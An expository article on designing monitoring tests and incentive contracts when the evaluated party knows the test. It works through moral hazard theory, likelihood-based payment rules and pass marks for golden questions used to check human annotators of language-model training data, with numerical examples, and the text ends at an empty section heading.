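# Choosing and calibrating a monitoring test when the evaluated party can anticipate it

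## What changes when the evaluated party knows the test?

A monitoring test is a rule that turns noisy data about someone's behaviour into a verdict or a payment. Employers, insurers and drug regulators rely on such rules because they cannot watch the behaviour itself. Statistics has a mature theory of how to build them, but most of it assumes that the behaviour stays the same whichever rule the tester picks. That assumption fails when the people being tested know the rule and care about the result. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how payments can steer behaviour the payer cannot see, addresses this case.

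Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study a case of this kind in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. A company pays a worker to label data for training a language model. Each item shows a prompt and two candidate responses, and the worker marks the better one. Careful labelling takes effort and random clicking takes almost none, but the company sees only the labels. It can't judge the worker by the trained model's performance, because training mixes this worker's labels with data from many other sources. Experts could check the labels, but as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) remark in *How Humans Help LLMs*, a company that can afford experts for hundreds of checks per worker could have the experts do the labelling instead. So the company checks only n labels, by placing n golden questions, tasks whose answers it already knows, among the ordinary ones. It adds a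 bonus to the worker's base pay if the checks go well.

The company here is the monitor, the party that designs the test and attaches consequences to it. Contract theory calls the monitor the principal and the worker the agent. The worker knows the test before choosing how to behave.

### The order of moves

*Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005), a textbook chapter, gives the standard sequence. The monitor offers a contract, which here means the test and the payment for each result, and the agent accepts or refuses. An agent who accepts chooses a level of effort that the monitor does not see. Chance then adds noise, the data arrive, and the consequence follows. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it and responds.

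The agent chooses effort before luck affects the result, so the worker cannot slack off after seeing that luck has already produced eight right answers. The monitor must also be able to commit to the agreement. Rasmusen assumes that courts will enforce it, but a court can enforce only conditions it can observe. The company can therefore promise a bonus for nine right answers out of ten, but it cannot usefully promise one for effort, which a court can't observe.

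Hidden effort would not be a problem if output tracked effort exactly, because the monitor could infer effort from output and pay accordingly. If the monitor could observe nothing that varies with effort, Rasmusen's agent would take the wage and do no work. Monitoring tests matter between these two cases, where a good result may come from hard work or from luck.

### The statistical terms

*How Humans Help LLMs*, by Liu and colleagues, describes the worker's care by a number η between 0 and 1. The worker treats an item seriously with probability η, and otherwise the label is a coin flip. If we assume for simplicity that a serious worker always gets a golden question right, a worker with care η answers each one correctly with probability (1 + η)/2, which is 90% for η = 0.8, 80% for η = 0.6, and 50% for someone who only guesses. Whether each answer is correct therefore behaves like the flip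 of a biased coin, the main example in *A Tutorial on Fisher Information* (Ly, Marsman and colleagues, 2017).

A **test statistic** is the number that the monitor computes from the data and uses to determine the verdict or payment. Ten coin flips can produce 1,024 sequences, but the number of heads can take only 11 values. In this model, once the monitor knows the number of heads, the order of the flips adds no information about the coin.

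The **pass mark** is the cutoff that the statistic must reach. A **false failure** is when an agent who behaved as intended fails, and a **false pass** is when an agent who did not behave as intended passes. Suppose the company wants η = 0.8 and asks ten golden questions. With a pass mark of eight, a worker who does what the company wants fails 7.0% of the time, and a pure guesser passes 5.5% of the time. Raising the mark to nine cuts the guesser's chance of passing to 1.1% but raises the false failure rate to 26.4%. For a given set of data and given behaviour, moving the mark reduces one error only by increasing the other.

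The **likelihood** is the probability of the observed data, treated as a function of the unknown behaviour. Ly and colleagues use the example of seven heads in ten coin flips. The probability of that count is 11.7% for a fair coin and 26.7% for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The parameter value that makes the observed data most probable is the **maximum likelihood estimate** (MLE), which here is 0.7. If the worker gets seven of ten answers right, their estimated care is 0.4.

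The **likelihood ratio** divides the probability of the data under one behaviour by their probability under another. Here it is 26.7/11.7, or about 2.3 in favour of the biased coin over the fair one. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence. The probability that the coin is biased also depends on how common biased coins are.

To compare a behaviour with slightly different ones, as is often useful, statisticians use the **score**, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the behaviour. For y heads in n flips of a coin with bias θ, the score is y/θ − (n − y)/(1 − θ). With seven heads in ten flips, it is +8 at θ = 0.5, zero at 0.7 and −6.25 at 0.8. Its sign shows whether the data favour a slightly higher or lower θ, and its size shows how strongly. When the parameter is the agent's effort, a positive score is evidence for slightly more effort and a negative score for slightly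 less.

**Fisher information** is the variance of the score, and it measures how well one observation distinguishes a behaviour from similar ones. One flip of a coin that lands heads with probability θ carries information 1/(θ(1 − θ)) about θ, which is 4 for a fair coin and about 11 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Independent flips add up, so n flips carry n times as much. If a large experiment is repeated many times, the MLE is roughly normally distributed around the true value, with a standard deviation of one over the square root of the total information. Twenty-five flips of a fair coin give a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 68% of the estimates fall within 0.1 of the true value. For a worker who gets 90% of golden questions right, a hundred questions give a standard deviation of 0.03.

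**Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence** measures how easily data from one distribution can be told apart from data from another. It is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation when the data come from the first distribution. The divergence per golden question is about 0.37 between a worker who gets 90% right and a guesser, about 0.037 between workers who get 90% and 80% right, and about 0.011 between 90% and 85%. This evidence adds up across questions, so separating 90% from 80% takes ten times as many questions as separating 90% from guesswork, and separating 90% from 85% takes more than thirty times as many. A small cut in effort is therefore very hard to detect, which matters more when workers have a reason to make one.

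### What the monitor could have, and what it gets

The labelling papers write the agent's utility as G(w) − E(η), where w is the payment, G is the value the agent puts on money and E is the utility lost to effort. The monitor's utility is μ(η) − w, where μ is the value of the labels. The **participation condition** requires the agent's expected utility to be at least U₀, what the agent would get by refusing the contract. **Incentive compatibility** requires the intended behaviour to be the agent's best available choice, given the test.

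The **first-best** is what the monitor could achieve if it observed behaviour directly. It would need to satisfy only the participation condition, so it would pick the η that maximises μ(η) − G⁻¹(E(η) + U₀), the value of the labels minus the smallest payment a worker would accept for that much care. A monitor with an imperfect test must also satisfy incentive compatibility. The **shortfall** is the gap between the first-best and what that monitor achieves.

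### Behaviour as a function of the test

Ly and colleagues give an example of an ordinary test. If a coin is fair, the MLE from ten flips should fall between 0.19 and 0.81 about 95% of the time, and a statistician who gets a value outside that range rejects fairness. The 5% error rate depends on both the cutoffs and the coin, but moving the cutoffs doesn't change the coin. In the labelling case, the worker's action depends on the contract, as Liu and colleagues point out, so changing the cutoff changes the action.

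An invented example shows the difference. The bonus is $20, the worker chooses among three levels of care, and the ten golden questions are the same as before. The worker's net gain is the expected bonus minus the cost of effort.

| Care (η) | Answers right | Cost of effort | Passes at mark 8 | Net gain at mark 8 | Passes at mark 9 | Net gain at mark 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (intended) | 90% | $12 | 93.0% | $6.60 | 73.6% | $2.72 |
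| 0.6 | 80% | $6 | 67.8% | $7.56 | 37.6% | $1.52 |
| 0 | 50% | $0 | 5.5% | $1.09 | 1.1% | $0.21 |

On paper, the pass mark of eight has error rates of 7.0% and 5.5%, but neither will occur in practice because the worker does best with η = 0.6. At that level the worker passes about two times in three, and every pass is a false pass. With this bonus, the mark of nine is the better test because it makes the intended care the worker's best choice, even though it fails a properly careful worker more than a quarter of the time.

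Suppose the labels are worth $40 to the company at η = 0.8, $30 at η = 0.6 and nothing from a guesser, and the worker could earn $12 elsewhere without effort. In the first-best, the company pays a flat $24 for η = 0.8 and keeps $16. With the mark at nine, it also keeps $16, because the base wage of $9.28 and the average bonus of $14.72 add up to $24. With the mark at eight, it pays $18 on average for labels worth $30 and keeps $12, which is $4 less, even though this test has the more attractive error rates.

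The zero shortfall at a pass mark of nine depends on the worker valuing a gamble at its average payoff. Most people want extra pay for bearing risk, and Rasmusen attributes the cost of hidden effort to this. A worker who sometimes loses the bonus despite doing everything right must get more on average to accept the job. Liu and colleagues note that without risk aversion the problem becomes trivial, and checking a single item is enough. With risk aversion, a more variable payment costs more. In the example, a $24 bonus at a pass mark of eight also makes η = 0.8 the best choice, by five cents, and the payment has less than half the variance it has with a $20 bonus at nine, so the pass mark and the bonus have to be chosen together.

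Limiting care to three levels is a simplification. A worker who can choose any level can cut back on care in smaller steps, and the probability of failure then shrinks with more data far more slowly than ordinary testing theory predicts. In both cases, the monitor first works out the worker's best response to each candidate test, then computes the error rates at that response.

### Less effort, altered data, private knowledge

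Working less is only one way to respond to a test, and it need not involve bad intent. Liu and colleagues assume none in *How Humans Help LLMs*, and mention tiredness and lack of expertise as ordinary causes of poor labels. The statistical model still holds, because a worker who has cut η from 0.8 to 0.6 produces exactly the data that the model predicts for η = 0.6. The monitor can therefore foresee the response and design around it.

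An agent may instead alter the data in ways the model leaves out. A worker who recognises the golden questions can answer those carefully and guess at everything else. The estimate of care on the golden questions is then accurate but gives no information about the labels the company wanted, so golden questions should look like ordinary ones. *How Humans Help LLMs* also contrasts its effort-saving worker with one, studied in other work, who deliberately misreports preferences to pull the pooled result towards their own taste. Such a worker may be trying very hard. Shifting the pass mark does little against selective effort or deliberate misreporting, because the likelihood used in the test describes a different process from the one that produced the data.

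The agent may also use private knowledge to decide whether to take the test and on what terms. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model this in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, using drug approval as their example. The regulator announces a threshold for statistical significance. The company, which knows more than the regulator about how well its drug works, then decides whether to run a trial and with how many patients, weighing the cost of the trial against the revenue from approval. In the model, the company cannot change how well the drug works, but the threshold affects which companies run trials and how much data they collect. A more lenient threshold may even lower a drug's chance of approval if it leads the company to change the size of its trial.

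Hossain and colleagues therefore define both errors at the company's best response, and they count an effective drug that its maker never submits as a false negative. An ordinary error rate, which covers only tested drugs, would miss it. They distinguish choosing whether to submit from falsifying results, which carries legal and reputational risks, and from p-hacking, which means adjusting samples or reporting selectively until a result looks significant. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) studies a population whose agents differ in this kind of private knowledge, so a single threshold does worse than thresholds fitted to each type.

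Economists would treat the first of these responses as a problem of hidden action and the last as one of hidden knowledge, but one agent can easily do both, and tamper with the data as well. The evaluator may not be able to tell from the results alone which of these is happening. If the pass rate among labelling workers rises after the company announces a stricter test, the workers may be taking more care, they may have learned to spot the golden questions, or the careless ones may have stopped applying.

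## Why should the consequence depend on a likelihood statistic?

Suppose that the worker can respond to the test only by taking more or less care. The company must decide how much to pay after each possible result. It could pay per right answer, set a pass mark or use a more elaborate rule. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, derived the best payment rule without assuming its form. Under that rule, the result affects pay only through the likelihood score, though the worker's attitude to risk affects how pay varies with that score.

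### Deriving the payment

Write x for the data, a for effort (the η of the labelling papers) and w(x) for the payment after x. The agent's utility, G(w) − E(η) in those papers, is now u(w) − c(a). The probability of x at effort a is f(x|a), and f_a(x|a) is its derivative with respect to a, the rate at which x becomes more probable as effort rises. A risk-neutral monitor that wants effort a picks the payments that make its average bill, Σ w(x)f(x|a), as small as possible under two conditions:

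- participation: Σ u(w(x))f(x|a) − c(a) ≥ U₀
- incentive compatibility: Σ u(w(x))f_a(x|a) = c′(a)

Under the second condition, a little more effort raises the agent's expected utility from pay by exactly the disutility of that extra effort, so the agent gains nothing by working slightly more or slightly less.

Lagrange's method attaches a price λ to the first condition and a price μ to the second. Now consider paying one dollar more after the result x. On average this costs the monitor f. It adds u′f to the agent's expected utility, which is worth λu′f to the monitor, and it adds u′f_a to the reward for effort, which is worth μu′f_a. If the payments are the best possible, cost and worth balance at every x, so f = λu′f + μu′f_a. Dividing by u′f gives Holmstrom's condition for a risk-neutral monitor:

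1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ · f_a(x|a)/f(x|a)

The left side is the number of dollars it takes to give the agent one more unit of utility. It rises with w when the agent is risk-averse, so a larger right side means a larger payment. λ is the monitor's cost of raising the agent's guaranteed utility by one unit, and μ is the cost of raising the agent's marginal reward for effort by one unit. The last fraction, f_a/f, is the score, which is the derivative of log f with respect to a.

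In the first-best, where only participation matters, the μ term vanishes and the agent gets the same wage after every result. Holmstrom proves that μ is positive when effort is costly and hidden, so pay is above that wage when the score is positive and below it when negative.

### Two golden questions

Suppose a worker has utility u(w) = 2√w, so 1/u′(w) = √w. The company wants η = 0.6, at which a worker gets 80% of golden questions right, and it asks two of them. The worker needs 8 units of utility to cover the effort and the outside option. At η = 0.6, extra care lowers the worker's utility by 2.5 units per unit of η, and this rate rises with η. If the company could see care, it would pay a flat $16, since 2√16 = 8.

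Each right answer adds 1/(1 + η) = 0.625 to the score, and each wrong one subtracts 1/(1 − η) = 2.5. The two conditions give λ = 4 and μ = 0.4.

| Right answers | Probability | Score | √w = 4 + 0.4 × score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | +1.25 | 4.5 | $20.25 |
| 1 | 32% | −1.875 | 3.25 | $10.56 |
| 0 | 4% | −5 | 2 | $4.00 |

The average payment is $16.50, so being unable to observe effort costs the company 50 cents. A worker who lowers η from 0.6 to 0.5 loses 0.25 units of expected utility from pay and saves slightly less than 0.25 units of effort.

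### There is nothing to infer

The company already knows how careful its worker was, because it designed the payments so that η = 0.6 would be the worker's best choice, and in the model the worker chooses it. Both sides therefore know that a worker who gets both questions wrong and is paid $4 was unlucky. Yet the table looks as if the company were using the results to infer the worker's care. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) calls this resemblance to statistical inference surprising because there is "nothing to infer" by the time the result arrives. He had already conceded in a footnote to the 1979 paper that reading the formula as inference "is not quite accurate".

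The consequence matters because it affects the worker's decision before the results come in. To make slacking unprofitable, the company has to take money away after results that slacking would make more common. The score measures this as the percentage change in a result's probability per unit of extra effort, so a penalty for a result with a very negative score falls mostly on workers who have cut back and seldom on those who haven't. Holmstrom describes the size of the score, |f_a|/f, as a benefit-cost ratio, where |f_a| measures how much a deviation from flat pay helps incentives and f measures how often the agent has to bear it.

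So the company must not relent. If it forgave the unlucky worker because everyone knows about the 0.6, the next worker would expect the same and take less care.

The payments can also look perverse if they are seen as rewards for results. Holmström considers output with a two-humped distribution, one hump for bad times and one for good. A result near the top of the bad-times hump suggests hard work in a poor market. A slightly better result may fall at the bottom of the good-times hump, which suggests slacking in a strong market. The best contract then pays less for the higher output. An agent who could destroy output would do so to earn more, so a monitor facing that possibility must ensure that pay never falls as output rises.

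### A small cut or a large one

The score compares the intended effort with efforts just beside it. In his lecture Holmström also treats an agent with only two choices, high effort H and low effort L, and there the condition becomes

1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ · [1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

with a likelihood ratio in place of the score. For two golden questions, with η = 0.6 as the high effort and pure guessing as the low one, the bracket is +0.61 for two right answers, −0.56 for one and −5.25 for none. A contract against guessing therefore puts nearly all its penalty on the worker who gets both wrong, and a single mistake counts about a ninth as much. In the earlier table a single mistake counted more than a third as much as two, because a worker who trims their care a little mostly makes one extra mistake.

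So the monitor has to know which deviation it is guarding against. Holmstrom's formula uses only the agent's first-order condition, which rules out small deviations but may miss a large one. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999, completed in 1975) shows that relying on this condition alone doesn't always give the right solution. It does in the golden-question example, because the worker's expected utility from pay rises linearly with η while the cost of care curves upwards.

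### Which signals are worth using

The company may have other data, such as the time the worker spent on each item. Suppose it already uses x and could add a second signal y. Under Holmstrom's condition, the payment should vary with y if the score computed from both signals does, and otherwise should not. By this **informativeness principle**, a free signal improves the contract if and only if it changes the score, given the data already in use. In statistical terms, y adds nothing useful exactly when x is a sufficient statistic for effort, as the number of right answers is.

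Holmstrom shows that even a very noisy signal does more good than harm if the monitor lets pay respond to it only slightly. The noise makes a risk-averse worker's pay more erratic, but when the response is small enough, the harm from the added risk is negligible next to the gain in incentives. This argument ignores the expense of collecting the signal and writing a more complicated contract.

His example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs before it fails. If another part that the repairman cannot affect can also fail, then knowing which part failed changes the score. A failure in the repairman's own part after time x gives x/a² − 1/a. A failure in the other part gives x/a², which is always positive because the repairman's part ran that long without failing. For the same running time, the repairman should get more when the other part fails.

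Insurance works the same way. If care makes a burglary less likely but doesn't affect how much the burglars take, the size of the loss adds no evidence about care beyond the fact that a burglary happened. A risk-neutral insurer should therefore charge a fixed deductible and pay the rest of the loss, however large.

A signal can also be valuable because it reveals luck. If other workers fail the same golden question, the question was probably hard, and a wrong answer to it is weaker evidence of carelessness. Economists call this kind of comparison relative performance evaluation, and Holmström warns that it can damage cooperation among coworkers or lead them to collude.

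The principle assumes that the monitor can adjust payments freely. A monitor restricted to a simple form of contract, such as a linear one, may do better to ignore an informative signal. The principle also assumes that only one deviation constrains the contract. Holmström notes that when the agent is indifferent among several deviations, the monitor has to weigh the evidence against a mixture of them.

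### A spread-out score and a steady payment

The informativeness principle separates useful signals from useless ones but doesn't measure how useful they are. In 1979 Holmstrom suggested that a signal is more valuable the more it makes the score vary, but thought this difficult to formalise. Son Ku Kim formalised it in 1995. *Optimal Monitoring Design* (Georgiadis and Szentes, 2020) states his result as follows. One monitoring system can secure the same effort as another at a lower expected cost if its distribution of scores is a mean-preserving spread of the other's, which means that probability is moved outwards while the average stays the same. The average score is always zero at the intended effort, so the ranking compares only how far the scores scatter around zero.

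The incentive condition explains why scatter in the score helps even though scatter in pay hurts. Since f_a equals the score times f, the condition requires the covariance between the agent's utility from pay and the score to equal c′(a). A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the standard deviation of the agent's utility from pay must be at least c′(a)/√I, where I is the Fisher information, the variance of the score. When the score varies widely, pay can respond weakly to it and still give enough incentive, but when the score barely varies, the monitor has to attach large differences in pay to small differences in the score.

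In the labelling example, using one golden question instead of two halves the variance of the score from 3.125 to 1.5625, so μ has to double to 0.8. The company then pays $20.25 for a right answer and $4 for a wrong one. The standard deviation of pay is $6.50, compared with $5.15 for two questions, and the average bill rises to $17. With n questions the average bill is $16 plus $1/n, so a hundred questions would reduce the cost of hidden effort to one cent.

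Kim's condition is stricter than a larger variance, and in many pairs of monitoring systems, neither system satisfies it relative to the other. Adding independent questions always satisfies it. If the agent has square-root utility and the payments the formula gives don't hit a floor, the variance alone determines which system has the lower average payment, because that payment then depends only on the mean and variance of the agent's utility from pay.

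### Mirrlees's rare and terrible penalty

If very negative scores are good occasions for a penalty, a monitor might look for the most negative score possible. Mirrlees did this for data of the form x = a + ε, where ε is normal noise with standard deviation σ. The score, (x − a)/σ², falls without limit as x falls. For low enough x, the right side of Holmstrom's condition is negative but the left side cannot be, so no payment satisfies the condition.

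Mirrlees found that contracts can come arbitrarily close to the first-best. In Holmström's description of these contracts, the monitor pays a flat wage unless x falls below a mark far under the intended effort, in which case the monitor imposes a huge penalty. If σ = 1 and an extra unit of effort lowers the agent's utility by one unit, the penalty must equal one divided by the normal density at the mark.

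| Mark, in standard deviations below the intended mean | False failures | Penalty needed, in utility | Expected loss to an agent who does as asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 19 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 226 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 7,470 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 165 million | 0.16 |

As the mark drops, the penalty grows enormously, but its probability shrinks even faster, so the expected loss falls towards zero. The monitor has to raise the flat wage only enough to make up for that loss. Its wage bill approaches the first-best level, though no contract reaches it.

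Penalizing results in the far tail works so well because they are nearly conclusive evidence that the agent slacked. A result four standard deviations below the intended mean is 33 times as probable for an agent whose effort is one standard deviation too low as for an obedient agent, and the ratio exceeds 13,000 at ten standard deviations below. Holmström compares this to the case of bounded noise. If the result x always lies between the agent's effort a and a + 1, any result below the intended a proves that the agent slacked, so the monitor can threaten a severe penalty that an obedient agent never suffers.

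The result depends on two assumptions and fails if either is dropped. The first is that the score has no lower limit. With two golden questions, the lowest possible score is −5, and one obedient worker in 25 gets it by answering both wrong. No result is therefore rare enough among obedient workers, or strong enough evidence of disobedience, to serve as the extreme tail in Mirrlees's argument.

The second is that penalties have no limit either, meaning the monitor can lower the agent's utility as far as it likes. In practice a worker can lose a bonus or a job, and courts won't enforce much more. If the largest possible penalty in the table were 20 units, the mark could go no lower than about two standard deviations below the mean, and the expected loss would stay near 0.42. The monitor then still can't achieve the first-best, but a best contract exists again. Holmstrom kept payments within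 a fixed range for this reason. Jewitt, Kadan and Swinkels (2008), in *Moral hazard with bounded payments*, prove that under such limits the best contract exists and is unique. With a minimum wage, this contract resembles a stock option, because the agent gets the minimum over a range of poor results and pay rises only for results above that range.

Holmström calls the normal-noise contract extremely unrealistic, partly because it is finely tuned to an agent who can only shift the mean of the data. A salesperson who watches the monthly total build up can delay or hurry sales around a target, and a contract with one sharp cutoff encourages this.

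### Buying evidence until it suffices

So far the monitor has taken its data as given, but in Georgiadis and Szentes's model it pays to collect them. The agent chooses effort once, and the monitor then watches a running total that rises at an average rate equal to the effort, plus random noise. Each unit of watching time costs the same, and the monitor can stop at any time, following a rule it announced in advance. The agent is risk-averse and must receive at least a minimum wage.

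The score at any moment is the running total minus what the intended effort would have produced by then. The path the total took does not matter. Each stopping rule produces a distribution of final scores with mean zero. The monitor can produce any such distribution with finite variance by choosing the right rule, and the minimum average watching time needed equals the variance. The monitor therefore faces a trade-off, because a more spread-out score makes incentives cheaper but requires more watching, which raises the cost of monitoring.

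Under conditions on the agent's utility, the solution is to monitor until the score reaches either a lower or an upper threshold. The agent receives the minimum wage at the lower threshold and that wage plus a fixed bonus at the upper. With thresholds of −1 and +4, chosen here for illustration, and noise of variance one per unit of time, monitoring an agent who works as intended lasts four units of time on average and ends in a bonus one time in five. If effort falls short by 0.25, the chance of the bonus drops to about 6%.

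Two wages are enough because monitoring ends at one of only two scores. The cost of ending at a given score combines the cost of watching, which curves upwards, with the cost of motivating the agent, which curves downwards over part of the range. Wherever the combined curve bends downwards, the monitor does better to keep watching until the score reaches one of the two points on either side.

This gives an economic reason for the single bonus that many employers pay, but only if the monitor can stop observing at any time. If the monitor fixed the length of observation in advance, scores would vary continuously, and the best contract would pay a different wage for each score, at least above the minimum. The company with ten golden questions has also fixed the length in advance, though it has only eleven possible counts. To use the two-threshold rule, it would have to add questions one at a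 time until the running score reached one of the thresholds.

The conditions on utility also matter. They hold for an agent with constant absolute risk aversion, and for one with constant relative risk aversion above one half. (The square-root worker's relative risk aversion is exactly one half.) Below that level, the monitor can use the reverse of Mirrlees's contract. The minimum wage rules out terrible penalties, but the monitor can get as close as it likes to the first-best by offering an enormous bonus that the agent very rarely wins. Here too the monitor already knows the effort, and it must commit to paying for observations from which it will learn nothing new.

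### A likelihood ratio for a controlled machine

In these models the agent picks a level of effort, whereas in *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (Jeong, Su and colleagues, 2026) it picks one of two controllers for a linear system, whose state changes from step to step with random disturbances. The better controller costs the agent more. The monitor can't see which one is running, only a noisy record of the system's output over time. In one of the two simulated applications the agent is a power generator that helps keep the grid's frequency stable, and in the other it is a member of a health insurer's weight-loss programme.

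Jeong and colleagues give the contract two payment levels so that agents can understand it. The monitor chooses the two amounts, the length of the record and the set of records that earn the higher amount. The best set is given by a likelihood ratio test. The agent gets the higher payment when the whole output path is at least κ times as probable under the costly controller as under the cheap one. The proof uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which states that a likelihood ratio test has the highest power for a given rate of false alarms.

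When the monitor can't fine the agent, the lower payment is zero. The utility of the higher payment equals the extra cost of good control, adjusted for delay, divided by β − α, where β and α are the chances of passing under the costly and the cheap controller. The higher payment therefore has to be larger when the test separates the two controllers poorly. In the weight-loss simulation, the best record length is 80 weeks out of a possible 200, and the payment is $217. The formula implies that the active regimen passes about 51 percentage points more often than the baseline regimen. A longer record would separate them better, but the participant discounts delayed money more heavily than the insurer does, so waiting makes the payment more expensive for the insurer.

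This result is narrower than Holmstrom's because it takes two payment levels as given instead of deriving them. The agent also chooses between only two controllers, so it cannot cut effort slightly or run the machine in a third way that earns the higher payment with less effort.

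## How does a pass mark on a maximum likelihood estimate work when the agent knows it?

A labelling worker has more freedom than an agent with two controllers, because the worker can take slightly less care on every item. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu and colleagues study how well a pass mark on the maximum likelihood estimate controls such a worker. More golden questions make the estimate more precise, but the worker knows this and can safely work closer to the mark. Workers who do exactly what the company wants therefore fail far more often than ordinary testing theory predicts.

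### The theorem and its assumptions

Let θ be the worker's effort, τ the pass mark and θ* the first-best effort. E(θ) is still the disutility of effort, and its derivative E′(θ) is the rate at which that disutility rises with effort. Since there are only two payments, the worker's attitude to risk affects the choice of effort only through W, the utility of the higher payment minus the utility of the lower. In this section, a "bonus of 2" means W = 2.

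The main result, Theorem 3.4, is that for large n some pass-fail contract makes θ* the worker's best choice while keeping the variance of the verdict below a constant times 1/√(n log n). The theorem also shows that this rate can't be improved in general, because in at least one example every pass-fail contract that induces θ* has a variance of at least that order. If P is the chance of passing, the variance is P(1 − P), which is almost the same as the false failure rate when failures are rare. Without the requirement that the contract induce θ*, a company could get zero variance by passing everyone, but it would then have no influence on effort.

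The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The worker is risk-averse, the marginal cost of effort never falls as effort rises, and θ* lies inside the range of possible efforts and isn't the least costly one.
- Pay always stays between two fixed limits, which are far enough apart to compensate any effort.
- The observations are independent draws from an exponential family, meaning that their density has the form h(d)·exp[θT(d) − A(θ)]. The curvature of A lies between two positive constants.
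- The score of each observation has a positive variance and a finite third moment.

For a worker with the square-root utility used earlier, the variance of utility from pay is W²P(1 − P), and the extra pay for bearing risk is exactly a quarter of that. With W bounded, the shortfall therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(n log n). The company might do slightly better by aiming for an effort other than θ*, but Liu and colleagues show that its best target approaches θ* as n grows.

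### Failing means a negative score at the mark

Under these assumptions the log-likelihood rises to a single peak at the MLE and then falls. So the estimate is below τ exactly when the score at τ, which is the slope of the log-likelihood there, is negative.

In the earlier coin example, the score was positive at 0.5 and negative at 0.8, so the estimate of 0.7 passes the first mark and fails the second. The company can compute the score at the mark and check its sign without finding the MLE.

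In an exponential family, the scores at any two values of θ differ only by a constant. A pass mark on the MLE is therefore also a cutoff on the score at θ*. This is the same score that appears in Holmstrom's condition, but here pay depends only on whether it reaches the cutoff.

### A bell-shaped incentive

Liu and colleagues suggest a normal distribution for workers who write model responses, whose quality varies randomly around their effort. If each observation is the effort θ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of one, the MLE is the average of the n observations and has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The worker then passes a mark of τ with probability Φ(√n(θ − τ)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

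The marginal incentive is the rate at which more effort raises the worker's expected reward. The proof computes it with an identity that also holds for other distributions: the derivative of the chance of passing is the average of the total score, counting results that fail as zero. For normal noise, the total score is √n times a standard normal variable X, and the worker passes when X is at least √n(τ − θ). Averaging X over those cases alone gives the normal density φ at that cutoff, so

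marginal incentive = W · √n · φ(√n(θ − τ))

The worker's marginal gain from raising θ is a bell curve centred on the pass mark. Its width is 1/√n, its height is about 0.4W√n, and the area under it is W. Four times as many observations make the bell twice as tall and half as wide. A worker far below or far above the mark gains almost nothing from a little more effort, because they are almost certain to fail or pass anyway.

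Golden questions produce the same shape. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues consider a worker who needs k right answers out of n, each right with probability p. The chance of passing rises with p at a rate of n times the probability of getting exactly k − 1 right out of n − 1. One answer decides the result only if exactly k − 1 of the others are right, which is most likely when the worker's expected number of right answers is close to k.

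### Where the worker stops

The worker adds effort as long as the marginal incentive exceeds the marginal cost, E′(θ). With enough data, the bell-shaped incentive curve is much higher than the marginal cost curve near the mark, so the two curves cross on each side of the mark. The left crossing is a local minimum of the worker's payoff, because the worker would gain by moving in either direction. At the right crossing the incentive falls below the marginal cost, so the worker stops there unless giving up altogether is better.

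Setting the incentive equal to E′(θ) and solving for the distance gives

θ − τ = √( log( nW² / (2πE′(θ)²) ) / n )

For large n this is about √(log n / n), so the worker keeps a safety margin of roughly √(log n) standard deviations of the estimate. As data accumulate, the margin shrinks because the standard deviation falls much faster than √(log n) grows.

The same condition determines how often the worker fails. The density of the estimate at the pass mark is √n·φ(√n(θ − τ)), and the worker chooses θ so that W times this density equals E′(θ). If the company wants θ*, the density at the mark must therefore be E′(θ*)/W for any number of observations. Below the mark the density dies away over a distance of about 1/√(n log n). Multiplying the two gives a false failure rate of about

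E′(θ*) / (W√(n log n))

In ordinary theory, the worker's effort θ and the mark τ are both fixed, so with n observations the false failure rate falls roughly as e^(−nD), where D is the KL divergence between data produced at the mark and data produced at the worker's effort. For unit normal noise, D is (θ − τ)²/2. With a strategic worker and a mark set for a target effort θ*, the distance θ − τ shrinks as n grows, so nD grows only like ½ log n. The false failure rate then falls roughly as 1/√n instead of exponentially. Extra data mostly allows the mark to be set closer to the target and only slightly reduces false failures.

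### A worked example

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, effort costs θ²/2, the bonus is 2 and the company wants θ* = 1. The marginal cost of effort at the target is then 1. With 100 observations, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the worker chooses θ = 1 if 2 × 10 × φ(z) = 1, where z is how many of these standard deviations the pass mark is below the target. This gives φ(z) = 0.05 and z = 2.04. The right pass mark is therefore 1 − 0.204 = 0.796, and a worker who chooses θ = 1 fails 2.1% of the time.

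With 10,000 observations, the condition becomes φ(z) = 0.005, so z = 2.96. The standard deviation is now 0.01, so the pass mark should be 0.970.

| Observations | Right mark | Margin in standard deviations | False failures at the right mark | False failures if mark and effort stayed at 0.796 and 1 | Actual effort if the mark stays at 0.796 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.796 | 2.04 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1.00 |
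| 1,000 | 0.920 | 2.54 | 0.55% | 6 in 100 billion | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.970 | 2.96 | 0.15% | about 10⁻⁹² | 0.83 |

A hundred times as much data reduces false failures by a factor of about 13. The figure of 10⁻⁹² would apply to a worker who kept their effort at 1 with the mark twenty standard deviations below it. A worker who knew the test would reduce their effort, because they could do so with almost no risk of failing.

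In the last column, the company collects more data and tells its workers, but leaves the mark unchanged. Effort drops to 0.83, and only 0.13% of workers fail, slightly fewer than at the correct mark. A manager who looked only at the pass rate would think the test had improved, although the work had become 17% worse.

Setting the mark at the target makes the worker aim too high. With 100 observations and a mark of 1, the worker aims for 1.19 to be reasonably sure of passing, which raises the disutility of effort from 0.50 to 0.71. The company has to compensate the worker for this, and by the definition of first-best, the extra quality is worth less than the extra compensation. With 10,000 observations, the worker would aim for only 1.03.

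### The worker who gives up

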